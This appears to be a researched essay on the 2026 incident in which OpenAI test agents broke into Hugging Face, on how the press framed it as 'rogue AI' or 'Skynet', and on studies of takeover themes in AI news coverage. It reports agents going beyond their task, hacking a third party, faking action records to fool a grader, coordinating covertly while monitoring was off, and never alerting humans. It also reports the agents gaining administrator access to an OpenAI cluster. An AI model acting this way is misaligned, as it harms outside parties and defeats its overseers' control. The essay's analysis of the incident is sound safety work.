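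OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators read dates from 7 July or later. By agreement, they did not examine the extent of the security compromise, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, or the quality of its own investigation and repairs. The counts of 41 workers and four repositories therefore come from OpenAI, and the investigators did not set out to confirm them. They also did not cover the episodes in training that began in May or the intrusion into OpenAI's own cluster after 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used free computing credit that they value at about $400,000.

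Another limitation is that AI agents did most of the reading behind the stories that journalists took from the report. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), and three people could not read that much in six days. The agents they used ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators warn that these AI readers often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and may have made those agents' work look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. The count of agents is more reliable than the stories because it came from a plain text search, which found 1,196 transcripts of runs that had touched the main message board in the week of the break-in.

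### July: "rogue" models and "Skynet Day"

For five days the culprit was unknown. Hugging Face had described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented it as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. Readers could still assume that a criminal had set the agent going. In the comments under Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader called the break-in "Literally the plot of terminator 2", and another agreed but said the film was Terminator 3.

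On 21 July, OpenAI attributed the break-in to its own models rather than to a criminal. Its announcement called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on their test. The announcement does not contain the word "rogue", but headline writers attributed the idea to OpenAI. Cluley (2026), in *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face*, quotes the headline "AI agent went rogue and hacked startup by itself, OpenAI reveals". NPR ran a similar headline, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

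These headlines are imprecise, but the event behind them was real. One company lost control of one set of test runs, and a second company shut them out within days. Another headline in Cluley's collection, "Humanity is no longer in control of its most awesome creation", extrapolates from this event to a larger danger, which requires further assumptions.

The Associated Press took the film comparison furthest. In an article republished by WTOP, it announced "Skynet Day" as the new shorthand for 22 July 2026, without quoting anyone who used the term. The companies' timelines list no events on that date. The agents were last active at Hugging Face on 13 July, and OpenAI announced its part on 21 July, so the term can only refer to the day of the news. The article likens the moment to scenes in which the alien queen of *Aliens* works an elevator, the raptors of *Jurassic Park* open a door and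 HAL reads the astronauts' lips. It says that the model used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's servers, but not what the model took from them.

About a third of the way down, the writer concedes that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand", and the closing lines repeat that it remains fictional. A person who reads the whole article will not think a machine war has begun, but they may still be left with an odd sense of proportion. The article brings in Israel's use of AI to suggest targets for military strikes as one more way in which the world resembles *The Terminator*, even though that use puts people's lives at stake and the break-in that gave "Skynet Day" its name did not.

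The break-in matches parts of the takeover plot. The agents got out of a closed environment, and some of them practised deception. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' actions, all of them in small trials. In every case they saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated grader, not people. The investigators describe no wish to harm or rule over anyone. Unlike the helpless humans in the takeover plot, Hugging Face's staff detected the agents and locked them out, though more slowly than they should have.

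### August: 1,200 runs become a civilization

The August reports gave the press new figures. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were separate runs, though they are easy to misread as 1,200 different AIs. Wijk and colleagues estimate that roughly 95 percent of the agents in the attack were runs of a single research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and that the other 5 percent were runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of runs, so most never took part in the message board.

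The number of copies still matters because they worked at the same time and shared what they found. Once one agent had confirmed a way into Hugging Face's files, others stopped their own work to help. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand joined in, although their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task.

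The word "civilizations" came from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose essay *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* was meant to explain the two reports in plain English. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) notes that neither report uses the word. According to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, Patel described three successive civilizations and gave individual agents nicknames from ancient Macedonia and Rome. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) attributes the essay's appeal to language models communicating in English, which made their message board look like a crowd of people talking.

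*Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) quotes several other commentators who used similar images. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network saw "a whole emergent AI society" in the messages. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, wrote that the agents "selected a leader, had kamikaze agents, and executed an attack".

Each part of Lieu's sentence, which Higgins treats as fantasy, has some basis in the investigators' report. The attack happened. The "kamikaze agents" were runs that gave up their own chance of a passing score to try something risky for the others, often after another agent had pressed them to do it. They had only a test result to lose, and many had little of their budget left. The claim that there was a leader has the weakest basis. One agent with an unusually large budget took over the notes of an earlier agent that had the same task, and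 while active it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. But other agents took on coordinating the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators describe no process by which the group selected any of these agents.

"Society" is a defensible word for some of this, since the agents divided up work and developed conventions such as posting HOLD or VETO to stop others from interfering. "Civilization" implies something that lasts and has its own purposes, and there is little evidence for that. The agents' shared purpose was to pass a test, and the main board was busy for about five days. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, and activity then died down. The investigators think some outside process ended those agents' runs. The agents also often got in each other's way, and OpenAI quotes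 one complaining that others had ignored its requests to pause.

The idea of successive civilizations also has some basis, because habits and tools did pass from one group of agents to the next through training and leftover files. OpenAI wiped the first message board in early July without understanding what it was, and the agents that built the next one came from a model that had trained while the first was in use. On 19 July, agents from another internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to get back in.

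Patel's most dramatic claim was that the last civilization ended up "taking over part of OpenAI itself". Higgins is wrong to call this preposterous, because OpenAI itself said, as Platformer points out, that the agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster between 13 and 19 July. But "taking over" goes further than the record, because it suggests that the agents were running the cluster for themselves. OpenAI reports that they obtained the access, that an alert went off the same day, and that its staff then removed the agents' accounts and began rebuilding the cluster. The outside investigators did not examine this part of the story, so OpenAI's account is the only evidence of how serious it was.

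Critics of the "civilization" essays also cannot rely on the investigators to play the incident down. Cotra wrote that it was "far more severe than I expected", partly because the agents were so ready to help each other when doing so did nothing for their own tasks (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 471*).

### Corrections, and corrections that overshot

Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* was among the earliest corrections, and most of it is still accurate. In July it challenged the "rogue" headlines, citing two experts who disagreed about whether the word fitted. It described the damage as Hugging Face had, including the unfinished check on customer data. Its account of a single agent looking for hidden answers was a fair reading of what the companies had disclosed by then, but the August reports superseded it.

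The Next Web's reassessment at the end of July focused on how ordinary the attack was. The agents took 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and used techniques that a capable human team would know. Kyle Ryan of the security company Pensar called it "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense". Hugging Face's own tools had spotted the activity but had not alerted staff strongly enough to get a prompt response. This is consistent with the August reports if "ordinary" refers only to the techniques, since several of the flaws the agents exploited were unknown to the companies whose software contained them.

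One expert appears on both sides of the coverage. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, told NPR on 23 July that the attack was "almost entirely self-directed". A week later, according to The Next Web, he said that some of the accounts were less a breach than a front door left open. The two statements are compatible, since an agent can act without human direction and also use access that was left open, but a reader who saw only one of the articles would have learned only half of his view.

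On 11 September the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published an analysis, which the conservative site Townhall summarised as finding that the break-in was mainly a human failure. Strong evidence supports that conclusion. OpenAI's staff switched off safeguards, gave the agents a shared login to a service that could reach the internet, set tasks that had no solution, and trained the main model to be highly persistent. They also restarted the tests after finding that agents had broken into the service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed, or failed to act on, several warnings.

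Some of those who blamed OpenAI also claimed that the system had only done what it was told. Two days after OpenAI's first announcement, the social scientist Hannes Cools told NPR that the AI "followed specific instructions based on the prompt". His reading was reasonable at the time, because the announcement described prompts directing the models to pursue complex attack paths. Higgins had had two months to read the August reports before writing, on 25 October, that the agents coordinated with each other "as they were instructed to do", and putting the words "cheating" and "hacking" in quotation marks.

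Those reports contradict the claim. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, and they exchanged messages through a channel nobody had authorised. Each agent had instructions to use one specified weakness in its assigned target, with a warning that it would fail if it used any other route. Some agents noted the problem in their reasoning. One wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and another that its instructions were to exploit the target, "not external HF". The second agent paused, and went ahead only after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

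Higgins is partly right about the coordination. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents on some tasks, and it believes that the unauthorised messaging grew out of that training. An agent that received a request on the board may also have treated it much like an instruction from a user. This gives people good reason to hold OpenAI responsible, but training a habit that spreads beyond its intended tasks is different from ordering the behaviour. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company called the break-in a failure of alignment as much as of security, meaning that its models had pursued their goals in ways it did not intend.

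Higgins also complains that the only working report, METR's, could not examine the permissions and restrictions in force. He is right about METR's limits, but OpenAI's technical report, which had been public since August, includes a section on how the company set up the test environment and what access the agents had. Readers may distrust that section because OpenAI was writing about itself.

Townhall made the more serious charge that OpenAI's engineers recognised that the model was exploiting a weakness, "chose not to intervene", and let the experiment continue to see what it could do. There is a real event behind this. On 27 June, responders followed an alert to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the shared service as a message board and a way into the network. On-call staff told them that stopping the run was not necessary. In hindsight, not stopping it was a bad decision,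 and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

But that was two weeks before the break-in and concerned a different run. Eight days later OpenAI did intervene, by taking the service offline, cancelling the agents' credentials and reporting the flaw to the company that makes the software. The agents that attacked Hugging Face started after 7 July and got out through a different flaw. OpenAI's report contains no sign that anyone there was watching on 11, 12 or 13 July. On 17 July OpenAI was asking Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The report also contains nothing to support Townhall's claim that staff let the run continue out of curiosity.

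Townhall gets two details slightly wrong. It describes the 1,200 agents as one model run 1,200 times, but there were two models. It also reports that 93 percent of the activity involved tasks no AI had ever solved. According to OpenAI, 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198, out of 898, that its own models had never solved. Neither error would matter much alone, but both make the episode look more like a routine experiment.

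Everything published about what OpenAI's staff saw, and when, comes from OpenAI. The company had an obvious interest in appearing to have missed the attack rather than tolerated it, and the outside investigators had agreed not to examine how it detected or responded to the agents. But the one detail Hugging Face could check for itself does fit OpenAI's account. OpenAI was still asking for credentials to be cancelled a week after the agents had lost their access.

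## Was "rogue AI" an accurate description?

Most of the experts who argued about the word "rogue" in July 2026 agreed on what the agents had done, but they used the word in two ways. It could mean that an AI system acted outside what its operator intended, or that it had hostile aims of its own, like the machines in films. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used it in the first sense. He told Scientific American that the agent was "definitely rogue" because a request to solve a task had turned into something clearly unintended, but he did not claim that it had developed malicious goals.

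Few others said which meaning they had in mind. In the same article, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, denied that the agent had run amok or gone rogue. Scientific American's own news report, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, used both descriptions. *What Went Wrong*, a summary from New York University's engineering school, also used "went rogue" in its headline. In it, the computer scientist Justin Cappos explained that AI models pursue their assigned goal by any available means unless someone trains them not to. Woodward's explanation was similar, although he rejected the term in the headline.

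### The case against the word

Critics of the word "rogue" said that OpenAI had switched off safeguards, set impossible tasks and built weak containment. They also said the agents were only pursuing the objective OpenAI had given them. The criticisms of OpenAI are largely true, but the claim about the agents, which matters most to the argument, has held up worst.

The writer Eryk Salvaggio makes the fullest case against calling the models rogue in *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published in Cybernetic Forests. He describes them as "off leash" instead, because OpenAI had removed what would have restrained them. The product filters were indeed off, and OpenAI says the system that monitors agents' written reasoning was off too. The company estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But Salvaggio goes too far when he writes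 that OpenAI turned off all of the safety mechanisms. Wijk and colleagues understood that neither model was a "helpful-only" version, one built to go along with any request, and a few agents did refuse. One saw the attack being discussed on the message board, called it "clearly unethical" and stayed out. The missing filters explain why nothing blocked the other agents, but they don't explain why those agents attempted the attack.

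Salvaggio also objects that OpenAI gave the models "a task with no answer, and no way to quit". OpenAI largely accepts this. It found that agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and it is now training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken. The impossible tasks help explain why the agents cheated, but it was still cheating, as it would be for a student facing an unanswerable exam question.

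Even people who accept the word "rogue" mostly agree with the critics that containment was poor. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that the test seemed neither well sandboxed nor well monitored. The computer scientist Cal Newport, who thinks there was no rogue agent, cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had received a warning about a "breakaway hacking incident" and that its staff were unsurprised when it happened. He concludes that the real issue was OpenAI's sloppiness. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, the cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley compares the models to a dog whose owner asks it to fetch a ball and leaves the garden gate open. If the nearest ball is in the park, the dog will go there, and nobody would call it rogue. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had tried to contain the models,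 though not securely.

On the model's objective, Woodward said, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, made the same point more carefully in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked* (2026). He argued that once OpenAI had removed the guardrails and given the model enough capability, "solve the test" and "compromise a third party to steal the answers" became the same instruction.

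Mogull wrote on the day OpenAI announced its involvement, five weeks before reports showed how narrow the agents' instructions were. Those reports also contradict Fortune's July interpretation that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Wijk and colleagues ran automated checks on 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent concluding that the attack on Hugging Face was part of the task.

"Objective" is also ambiguous. OpenAI wanted to learn whether its models could break into programs by a given method, while most of the agents were trying to get a passing grade. A system can pursue the grade and abandon the task, as the pharmacy system does when it leaves errors out of its log.

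Some agents drifted further. One wrote that it had started on an exploit challenge and "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Wijk and colleagues had AI tools label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing more than one motive for each. The tools labeled 97 as seeking access to the grader or information about it, and 21 as trying to help other agents. The investigators did not check these labels in detail. If they are roughly right, a minority of agents had picked up aims from each other that OpenAI never assigned. Neither the critics nor their opponents had supposed this in July.

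### Reading a mind into the logs

Salvaggio has another objection, which doesn't depend on what the instructions said. He argues that once people attribute a mind to a system, they interpret everything it does differently. Words such as "coordinate" and "think" then suggest plotting, which makes the episode look scarier than it was. He prefers to call the agents a "stochastic flock", adapting "stochastic parrot", a critics' term for a language model that recombines text without understanding it.

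He backs this up with an account of how the models produce text. Developers give a model questions with checkable answers and reward wording that reliably leads to correct answers. He says a model is more likely to reach the answer the longer it writes, so training favours words like "perhaps" and "maybe", which keep the text going. An agent that writes "perhaps" before looking for answers online is therefore doing what its training reinforced.

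The transcripts need careful reading. When an agent finds the message board and writes "OH MY GOD!", this doesn't prove that it feels excited. A reader who takes it as proof will find it easy to see loyalty and ambition in the messages that follow.

But the objection doesn't remove the evidence that the agents had registered the limits of their task. Salvaggio insists that the text a model writes "is the reasoning", not a product of it. If so, an agent's written statement that the attack is outside the intended scope is part of the process that produced the attack. Salvaggio quotes an agent that wrote such a statement and then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Even without attributing a mind to the system, one can say that its working text included the relevant limit and that the limit did not change what it did.

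People who reject the word "rogue" use less frightening comparisons than Skynet, but they also find it hard to avoid attributing motives to the model. Buckley compares it to a dog that wants a ball, and Mogull concludes that it "just wanted to pass the test".

### Why "it only did its task" is a weak defence

AI safety researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues goals, or uses means, that its operators did not intend and would not accept. One of their standard examples is a machine that carries out its instructions too single-mindedly, so by their definition a system can be misaligned even if it only did its assigned task.

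The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that an AI can be misaligned even when it is, in some sense, only doing what it was told. He concedes much of the critics' case, including that the test itself suggested hacking, that OpenAI had turned off some guardrails, and that it may have botched the test environment. He also grants that the AI was in some sense following instructions, but answers, "But that's how misalignment was always going to work!" The machine in Bostrom's paperclip example is also doing what somebody told it to do.

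In *Going rogue*, the mathematician Olle Häggström applies the same example to Buckley's remarks. He accepts nearly all of Buckley's facts, including that the models kept the objective they were given, but objects to what readers will conclude from the remarks. If an AI can destroy the world with paperclips and still count as one that "didn't go rogue", the phrase can no longer imply that there is nothing to worry about.

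Häggström is right about the phrase, but the objection fits Newport better than Buckley, who also said that security professionals should take the models' capabilities seriously. Newport tells readers outside cybersecurity that there is "not much to personally worry about". One of his reasons is that a language model cannot develop malicious intent, but an AI system can do damage without it.

People can disagree about the word "rogue" and still largely agree about the incident. Mogull agrees with Alexander on nearly everything except the title of Mogull's own article. He denies that the model was malicious or had goals of its own, but he still calls the break-in "a textbook alignment failure". He cites research published that month by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found that every leading model it tested had cheated in cybersecurity evaluations. He expects the problem to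 grow as models become more competent.

A weakness of the reply is that misalignment is such a broad category. OpenAI illustrates it with a program from about ten years ago that was supposed to win a boat race but instead kept circling to collect the same targets for points. That program was misaligned too, but it would be silly to call it rogue. Calling the July break-in "rogue" therefore requires more than an unintended shortcut. Hobbhahn gives a better reason, which doesn't apply to the boat program. He said that breaking into a second company was clearly not an acceptable means of solving the task.

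### Predictions and resemblances

Helen Toner directs a research centre on security and emerging technology at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), she calls it "an open secret" among AI developers that they had long expected such an incident and that the best scientists still do not know how to prevent one. The reason she gives is reward hacking, the tendency of AI agents to meet a goal in ways nobody intended, sometimes by outright cheating.

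A prediction that comes true is much stronger evidence for a theory than a resemblance noticed afterwards, because the prediction could have failed. The takeover plot has several parts, and a motivated reader can match at least one of them to almost any AI story. People matched it to Facebook's chatbots and to Moltbook, though no machine was escaping human control in either case. If the match turns up whether or not a system is dangerous, it is weak evidence of danger. The Associated Press mixed the two kinds of evidence when, as Newport quotes it, it joked that the director of *The Terminator* had warned everyone and then called the break-in a "told-you-so moment" for researchers. Readers can check the researchers' claim against what they published and when.

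Toner wrote her article a week after OpenAI's announcement, so it is testimony about what insiders had expected, not a forecast. Older documents support her account. The investor Tomasz Tunguz lists several in the notes to a blog post, including Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and a 2020 article from the AI company DeepMind on systems that satisfy the literal wording of an objective but not its purpose. These arguments are so general that many different events would have fitted them.

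*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that Alexander helped to write, made a riskier prediction, that companies would go on to train language models to complete long tasks and that this training would instil goals built around succeeding at them. In his summary for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that many people had come to believe language models made the paperclip story obsolete, because the models imitate human writing and one told to imitate a nice person will be nice. *AI 2027* described this as a temporary reprieve that the later training would end.

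These two views led to different expectations, and the break-in fits *AI 2027* better. There is also some evidence for the mechanism. OpenAI reports that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the model's tools became more common during a training run that contributed to its main model, and that training then reinforced them. However, Alexander is assessing his own work. Even if the scenario is right about how training shapes an agent's goals, that does not establish its much larger claims, including an ending in which AI wipes out humanity.

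The most specific warning, in the *Financial Times* report, was about a breakaway hacking incident at OpenAI itself. Newport and Toner both stress that people in the industry expected the break-in, but Newport finds this reassuring and Toner finds it alarming. The expectation alone supports neither reaction, and an expected event can still do harm.

Toner was wrong, through no fault of her own, to describe the break-in as the first known cyberattack that an AI had conceived, designed and carried out. Within days, as Häggström noted, Anthropic disclosed three incidents involving its own models, the earliest from April. The disclosure nevertheless strengthens her argument that such events were to be expected.

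### Two variations

Changing one detail of the story at a time shows which facts each side's argument needs.

The argument over the word "rogue" doesn't depend on the missing product safeguards. If the agents had done exactly the same things with every safeguard switched on, Woodward could still say that the system was asked to do something and did it, and Alexander and Hobbhahn could still say that it did something its operators would have forbidden. The missing safeguards do affect how often people should expect such behaviour outside a test.

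After the July break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model attacks the systems around it during ExploitGym tasks. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. This is evidence against treating the break-in as a preview of the public product. But OpenAI ran the evaluation itself, its account does not give the underlying rates, and a hundredfold drop may not be enough. Suppose the rate fell from one run in 20 to one in 2,000. These rates are invented, but a company could realistically launch 20,000 runs, and ten of them would still attack the systems around them. Even a few attacks could matter, because in July one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others.

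Suppose the intruder had been a human contractor, hired by a security firm to test one program by one method, which turned out not to work. He slipped out of the room where he was told to stay, took other people's passwords and entered a second company's servers to find out how the firm would mark his work. He wrote in his notes that this was arguably unauthorised. Few people would accept that he had only done his job, and many would say he had gone rogue, without thinking he had anything against the second company. When "rogue" describes a person, an ordinary meaning is that they acted outside their instructions.

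Hugging Face went to law enforcement, much as it would have after a break-in by a human hacker. When OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He was talking about the people at OpenAI, not the models.

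The contractor analogy also supports the critics, because a sensible investigator would examine the firm as well as the contractor. She would ask why it gave him an impossible job with nobody watching, after earlier contractors had broken out of the same room. If 700 contractors from one firm behaved this way, she would look hard at how it trains them. Salvaggio's main worry about the word "rogue" is that it presents AI as a "system from nowhere", which draws attention to the technology and hides the human decisions that built it. The two judgements are compatible, because a person can go rogue at a negligent firm.

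The comparison with a contractor fails when it comes to guilt. A contractor has a conscience and a career to lose, and he can telephone his client. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six transcripts in which an agent even considered telling a human what was going on, and no agent did. One noted that there was no user to notify. Nobody has shown that an agent can be guilty as a person can, so Buckley's dog may be the better comparison here, although the agents, unlike a dog, could read their instructions and discussed them at length.

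### Facts, words and forecasts

The August reports settled some of the factual questions in the July dispute. The agents had gone beyond their instructions, though the investigators found only rare and weak reasoning about how to avoid human notice. Alexander had wondered in July whether the AI would have manipulated Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest route. In the one comparable case that Wijk and colleagues describe, an agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it.

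Alexander also asked whether the AI would have resisted being switched off, which neither OpenAI's account nor the outside investigation establishes. The investigators' remit did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI also removed some details of the main model's training from the investigators' report.

The dispute over "rogue" was mostly about what the word means. Woodward, Buckley and Newport rejected the term and Hobbhahn and Alexander accepted it, but none of the five claimed that the agents were hostile to anyone. The term was accurate if it means acting outside what the operator intended, but the record does not support it if it means having hostile aims. Alexander also cites a stricter definition from Samuel Hammond, who reserves "rogue AI" for a system that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control, and who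 would class the July agents as merely misbehaving. A headline has no room to explain which meaning is intended, but "AI agents broke test rules and hacked a company" would fit in the same space and avoid the ambiguity.

Newport, Mogull and Häggström can all accept the same account of what happened in July, but they still disagree about the future. Newport regards language models as unpredictable tools that cause trouble when a company is careless with them, so more care should keep the trouble rare. Mogull expects the same behaviour to become more dangerous as models improve, and Häggström asks how long it will be before agents get into hospitals, banks and nuclear weapons systems. They differ over whether containment and training will improve faster than the models' ability to get around them. One break-in at a company that had left its monitoring off is not enough evidence to settle that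 question.

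## How much AI coverage uses the takeover story, and what incident databases inherit from it

Facebook's chatbots, the drone that never flew and the Hugging Face break-in all produced memorable takeover headlines, but these are a poor guide to how common the takeover story is. Researchers who have collected thousands of articles about AI, whatever their subject, and counted the themes in them mostly find that takeover themes are a minority, well behind jobs, political deception, privacy and bias. Their results also matter for the public databases of AI incidents, which depend heavily on the same news.

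### The baseline before ChatGPT

The usual historical baseline is Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz's *Long-term trends in the public perception of artificial intelligence* (2017), which covers 30 years of articles in *The New York Times*. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) reports that the study documented growing concern about losing control of AI, along with hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) instead cites the study as showing that the discussion had become much more optimistic since 2010. Both can be true, since fear of losing control can grow while hope grows faster.

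Ryazanov and colleagues report in their review that most other researchers who studied the period before ChatGPT also found the coverage positive overall. When journalists wrote about dangers, loss of control was one of several, alongside bias, job losses and war. Much of this research relied on *The New York Times*, so its findings may not apply to the free websites where many people read their news.

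### Harms in the news of 27 countries

The broadest recent count comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). The researchers gathered links to 1.2 million English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024, and kept those from national news outlets with a known political leaning. Paywalls and dead links blocked most of these, leaving 42,853 articles in 27 countries. The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarise every negative effect of AI that each article described. GPT-4o found negative effects in 16,312 articles and sorted the effects into categories.

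| Kind of harm | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Abusive or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
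| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

An article could count in more than one row. Economic risks appeared in about 25 percent of the articles, more than three times the 7.2 percent for existential risks. These percentages are shares of the articles that report some harm. The existential-risk articles number about 1,180, which is less than 3 percent of the AI articles the team could read.

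The existential category only partly overlaps with the takeover story. It includes sober warnings from researchers that may not involve a villain or an AI escaping. It also misses articles about job losses that use a picture of the Terminator but never mention extinction. The share of articles that use the takeover story could therefore be higher or lower than 7 percent.

GPT-4o also put about 15 percent of 1,060 summaries into a plainly wrong category, judging by the researchers' own labels. They dropped six of their twelve categories because the model failed to recognise them reliably. One of the six covered poor performance, safety failures and disruption of services, and would include a misplaced decimal point in a hospital pharmacy. The study therefore can't show whether takeover themes get more or less space than ordinary malfunctions.

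Existential risks came up most often in European and Middle Eastern coverage, at 9.0 percent, and least often in African coverage. Outlets on the political right mentioned them slightly more often than those on the left, at 9.1 percent against 6.8 percent. The figure of 23.1 percent for right-leaning outlets in Oceania deserves little weight, because the researchers describe these outlets as only marginally present in their sample, and three articles out of 13 would give the same percentage.

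### Politics and the limits of a category

The same team examined six countries more closely in a companion study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). It covers the same period and draws on the same index of online news, so it does not independently confirm the first study. This time the team used the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risk. GPT-4o's agreement with human labels was 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.60 in the larger study.

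Stories about AI escaping human control fall under "AI system safety, failures, & limitations", a category that covers everything from an unreliable chatbot to the end of civilisation. Among articles that reported a harm, 20.0 percent in the United States and 21.4 percent in Israel were in this category. In American coverage it was about as common as discrimination (20.2 percent) and misinformation (19.5 percent), but less common than deliberate misuse (31.1 percent) and socioeconomic and environmental harm (37.3 percent). The researchers do not report how much of the category concerned AI escaping human control, so these figures do not show how prominent takeover themes were.

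The researchers' examples suggest that coverage in this category varied with the outlet's politics. Left-leaning American outlets wrote about the weaknesses of current products, such as ChatGPT's "crude guardrails that can be easily broken". Right-leaning outlets concentrated on dangerous capabilities that might cause mass deaths or a loss of control over civilisation. The researchers illustrate this contrast with quotations but do not measure it.

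Discrimination and toxic content are an even clearer example. This category appeared in 36.1 percent of the harm articles from right-leaning American outlets and 24.9 percent of those from left-leaning ones, but the two groups were concerned with different problems. Right-leaning outlets complained that AI systems were biased against conservatives, while left-leaning ones reported on software that turned down mortgage applicants of colour and on a pregnant woman arrested after a false facial recognition match. A category identifies an article's subject but not its frame, which in Entman's sense also includes who caused the problem and what should be done about it.

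### When journalists use the language of danger

Ryazanov and colleagues come closer to measuring how journalists write. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*, published from six months before the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to six months after it. They used software to assign "semantic frames" to every sentence that mentioned AI. A semantic frame is narrower than a frame in Entman's sense. It is a template for a type of situation, with roles to fill. The frame for the word "warning", for example, has roles for a speaker and a topic.

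After the launch, the number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842, and the share with at least one danger-related template rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. The sites therefore went from publishing about 50 articles with these templates each month to about 377. The tone of AI coverage became only slightly darker, but a general news reader would have come across AI and danger together more than seven times as often.

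A sentence that fits a danger template may not present AI as the danger, since it could be about software that spots tumours. Two of the researchers therefore read 200 of the danger sentences from before the launch and 200 from after it. The share in which AI was the source of the danger roughly doubled, from about a third to about two-thirds. Their counts of the specific dangers in those sentences seem to contradict the 27-country study. After the launch, one reader counted 33 sentences about existential risk and 11 about jobs, and the other counted 35 and 16. Existential risk was the most common specific danger, ahead of crime and cheating, and only vague mentions of "risks" and "dangers" were more frequent.

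The conflict comes largely from how each team chose its material. Ryazanov and colleagues picked sentences containing words about danger, such as those for warning, killing and catastrophe. A report that a bank will replace its clerks with software may contain none of these words, but GPT-4o would still have recorded a harm. Extinction is therefore prominent in alarming coverage of AI but uncommon in coverage of AI's harms as a whole. People may well remember the frightening articles best.

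After ChatGPT launched, existential risk's share of the sentences that presented AI as dangerous fell from about a third to about a quarter, because mentions of fraud, cheating and unspecified risks grew faster. Artificial general intelligence, the hypothetical AI that could match people at most tasks, appeared in about 1.9 percent of articles both before and after the launch.

Verbs of intention helped make Facebook's chatbots look like plotters, but in the same study, much of the anthropomorphic language had little to do with machines seizing power. Sentences that cast AI as a thinker or speaker fell from 3.2 to 2.3 percent of sentences about AI after the launch. More than a fifth of the earlier ones used a single cliché, in which "AI thinks" a celebrity will look a certain way at 70, and many of the later ones reported what a chatbot "said".

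### A theme among many

Anthis and colleagues studied how people make sense of AI in general, not only its harms. They analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023, and interviewed people who work in AI. They used software to find clusters of words that people use in similar contexts, then labelled each cluster themselves.

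Several clusters fit the takeover story. In the newspapers, one labelled "Dystopia" contains words about science fiction and dark futures, and another concerns campaigns against existential risk and autonomous weapons. On Twitter, the words closest to "Existential Risk" include "take over", "singularity" and "wipe out". There are also dozens of other clusters, on subjects as varied as cancer, customer service, surgery and robot vacuum cleaners.

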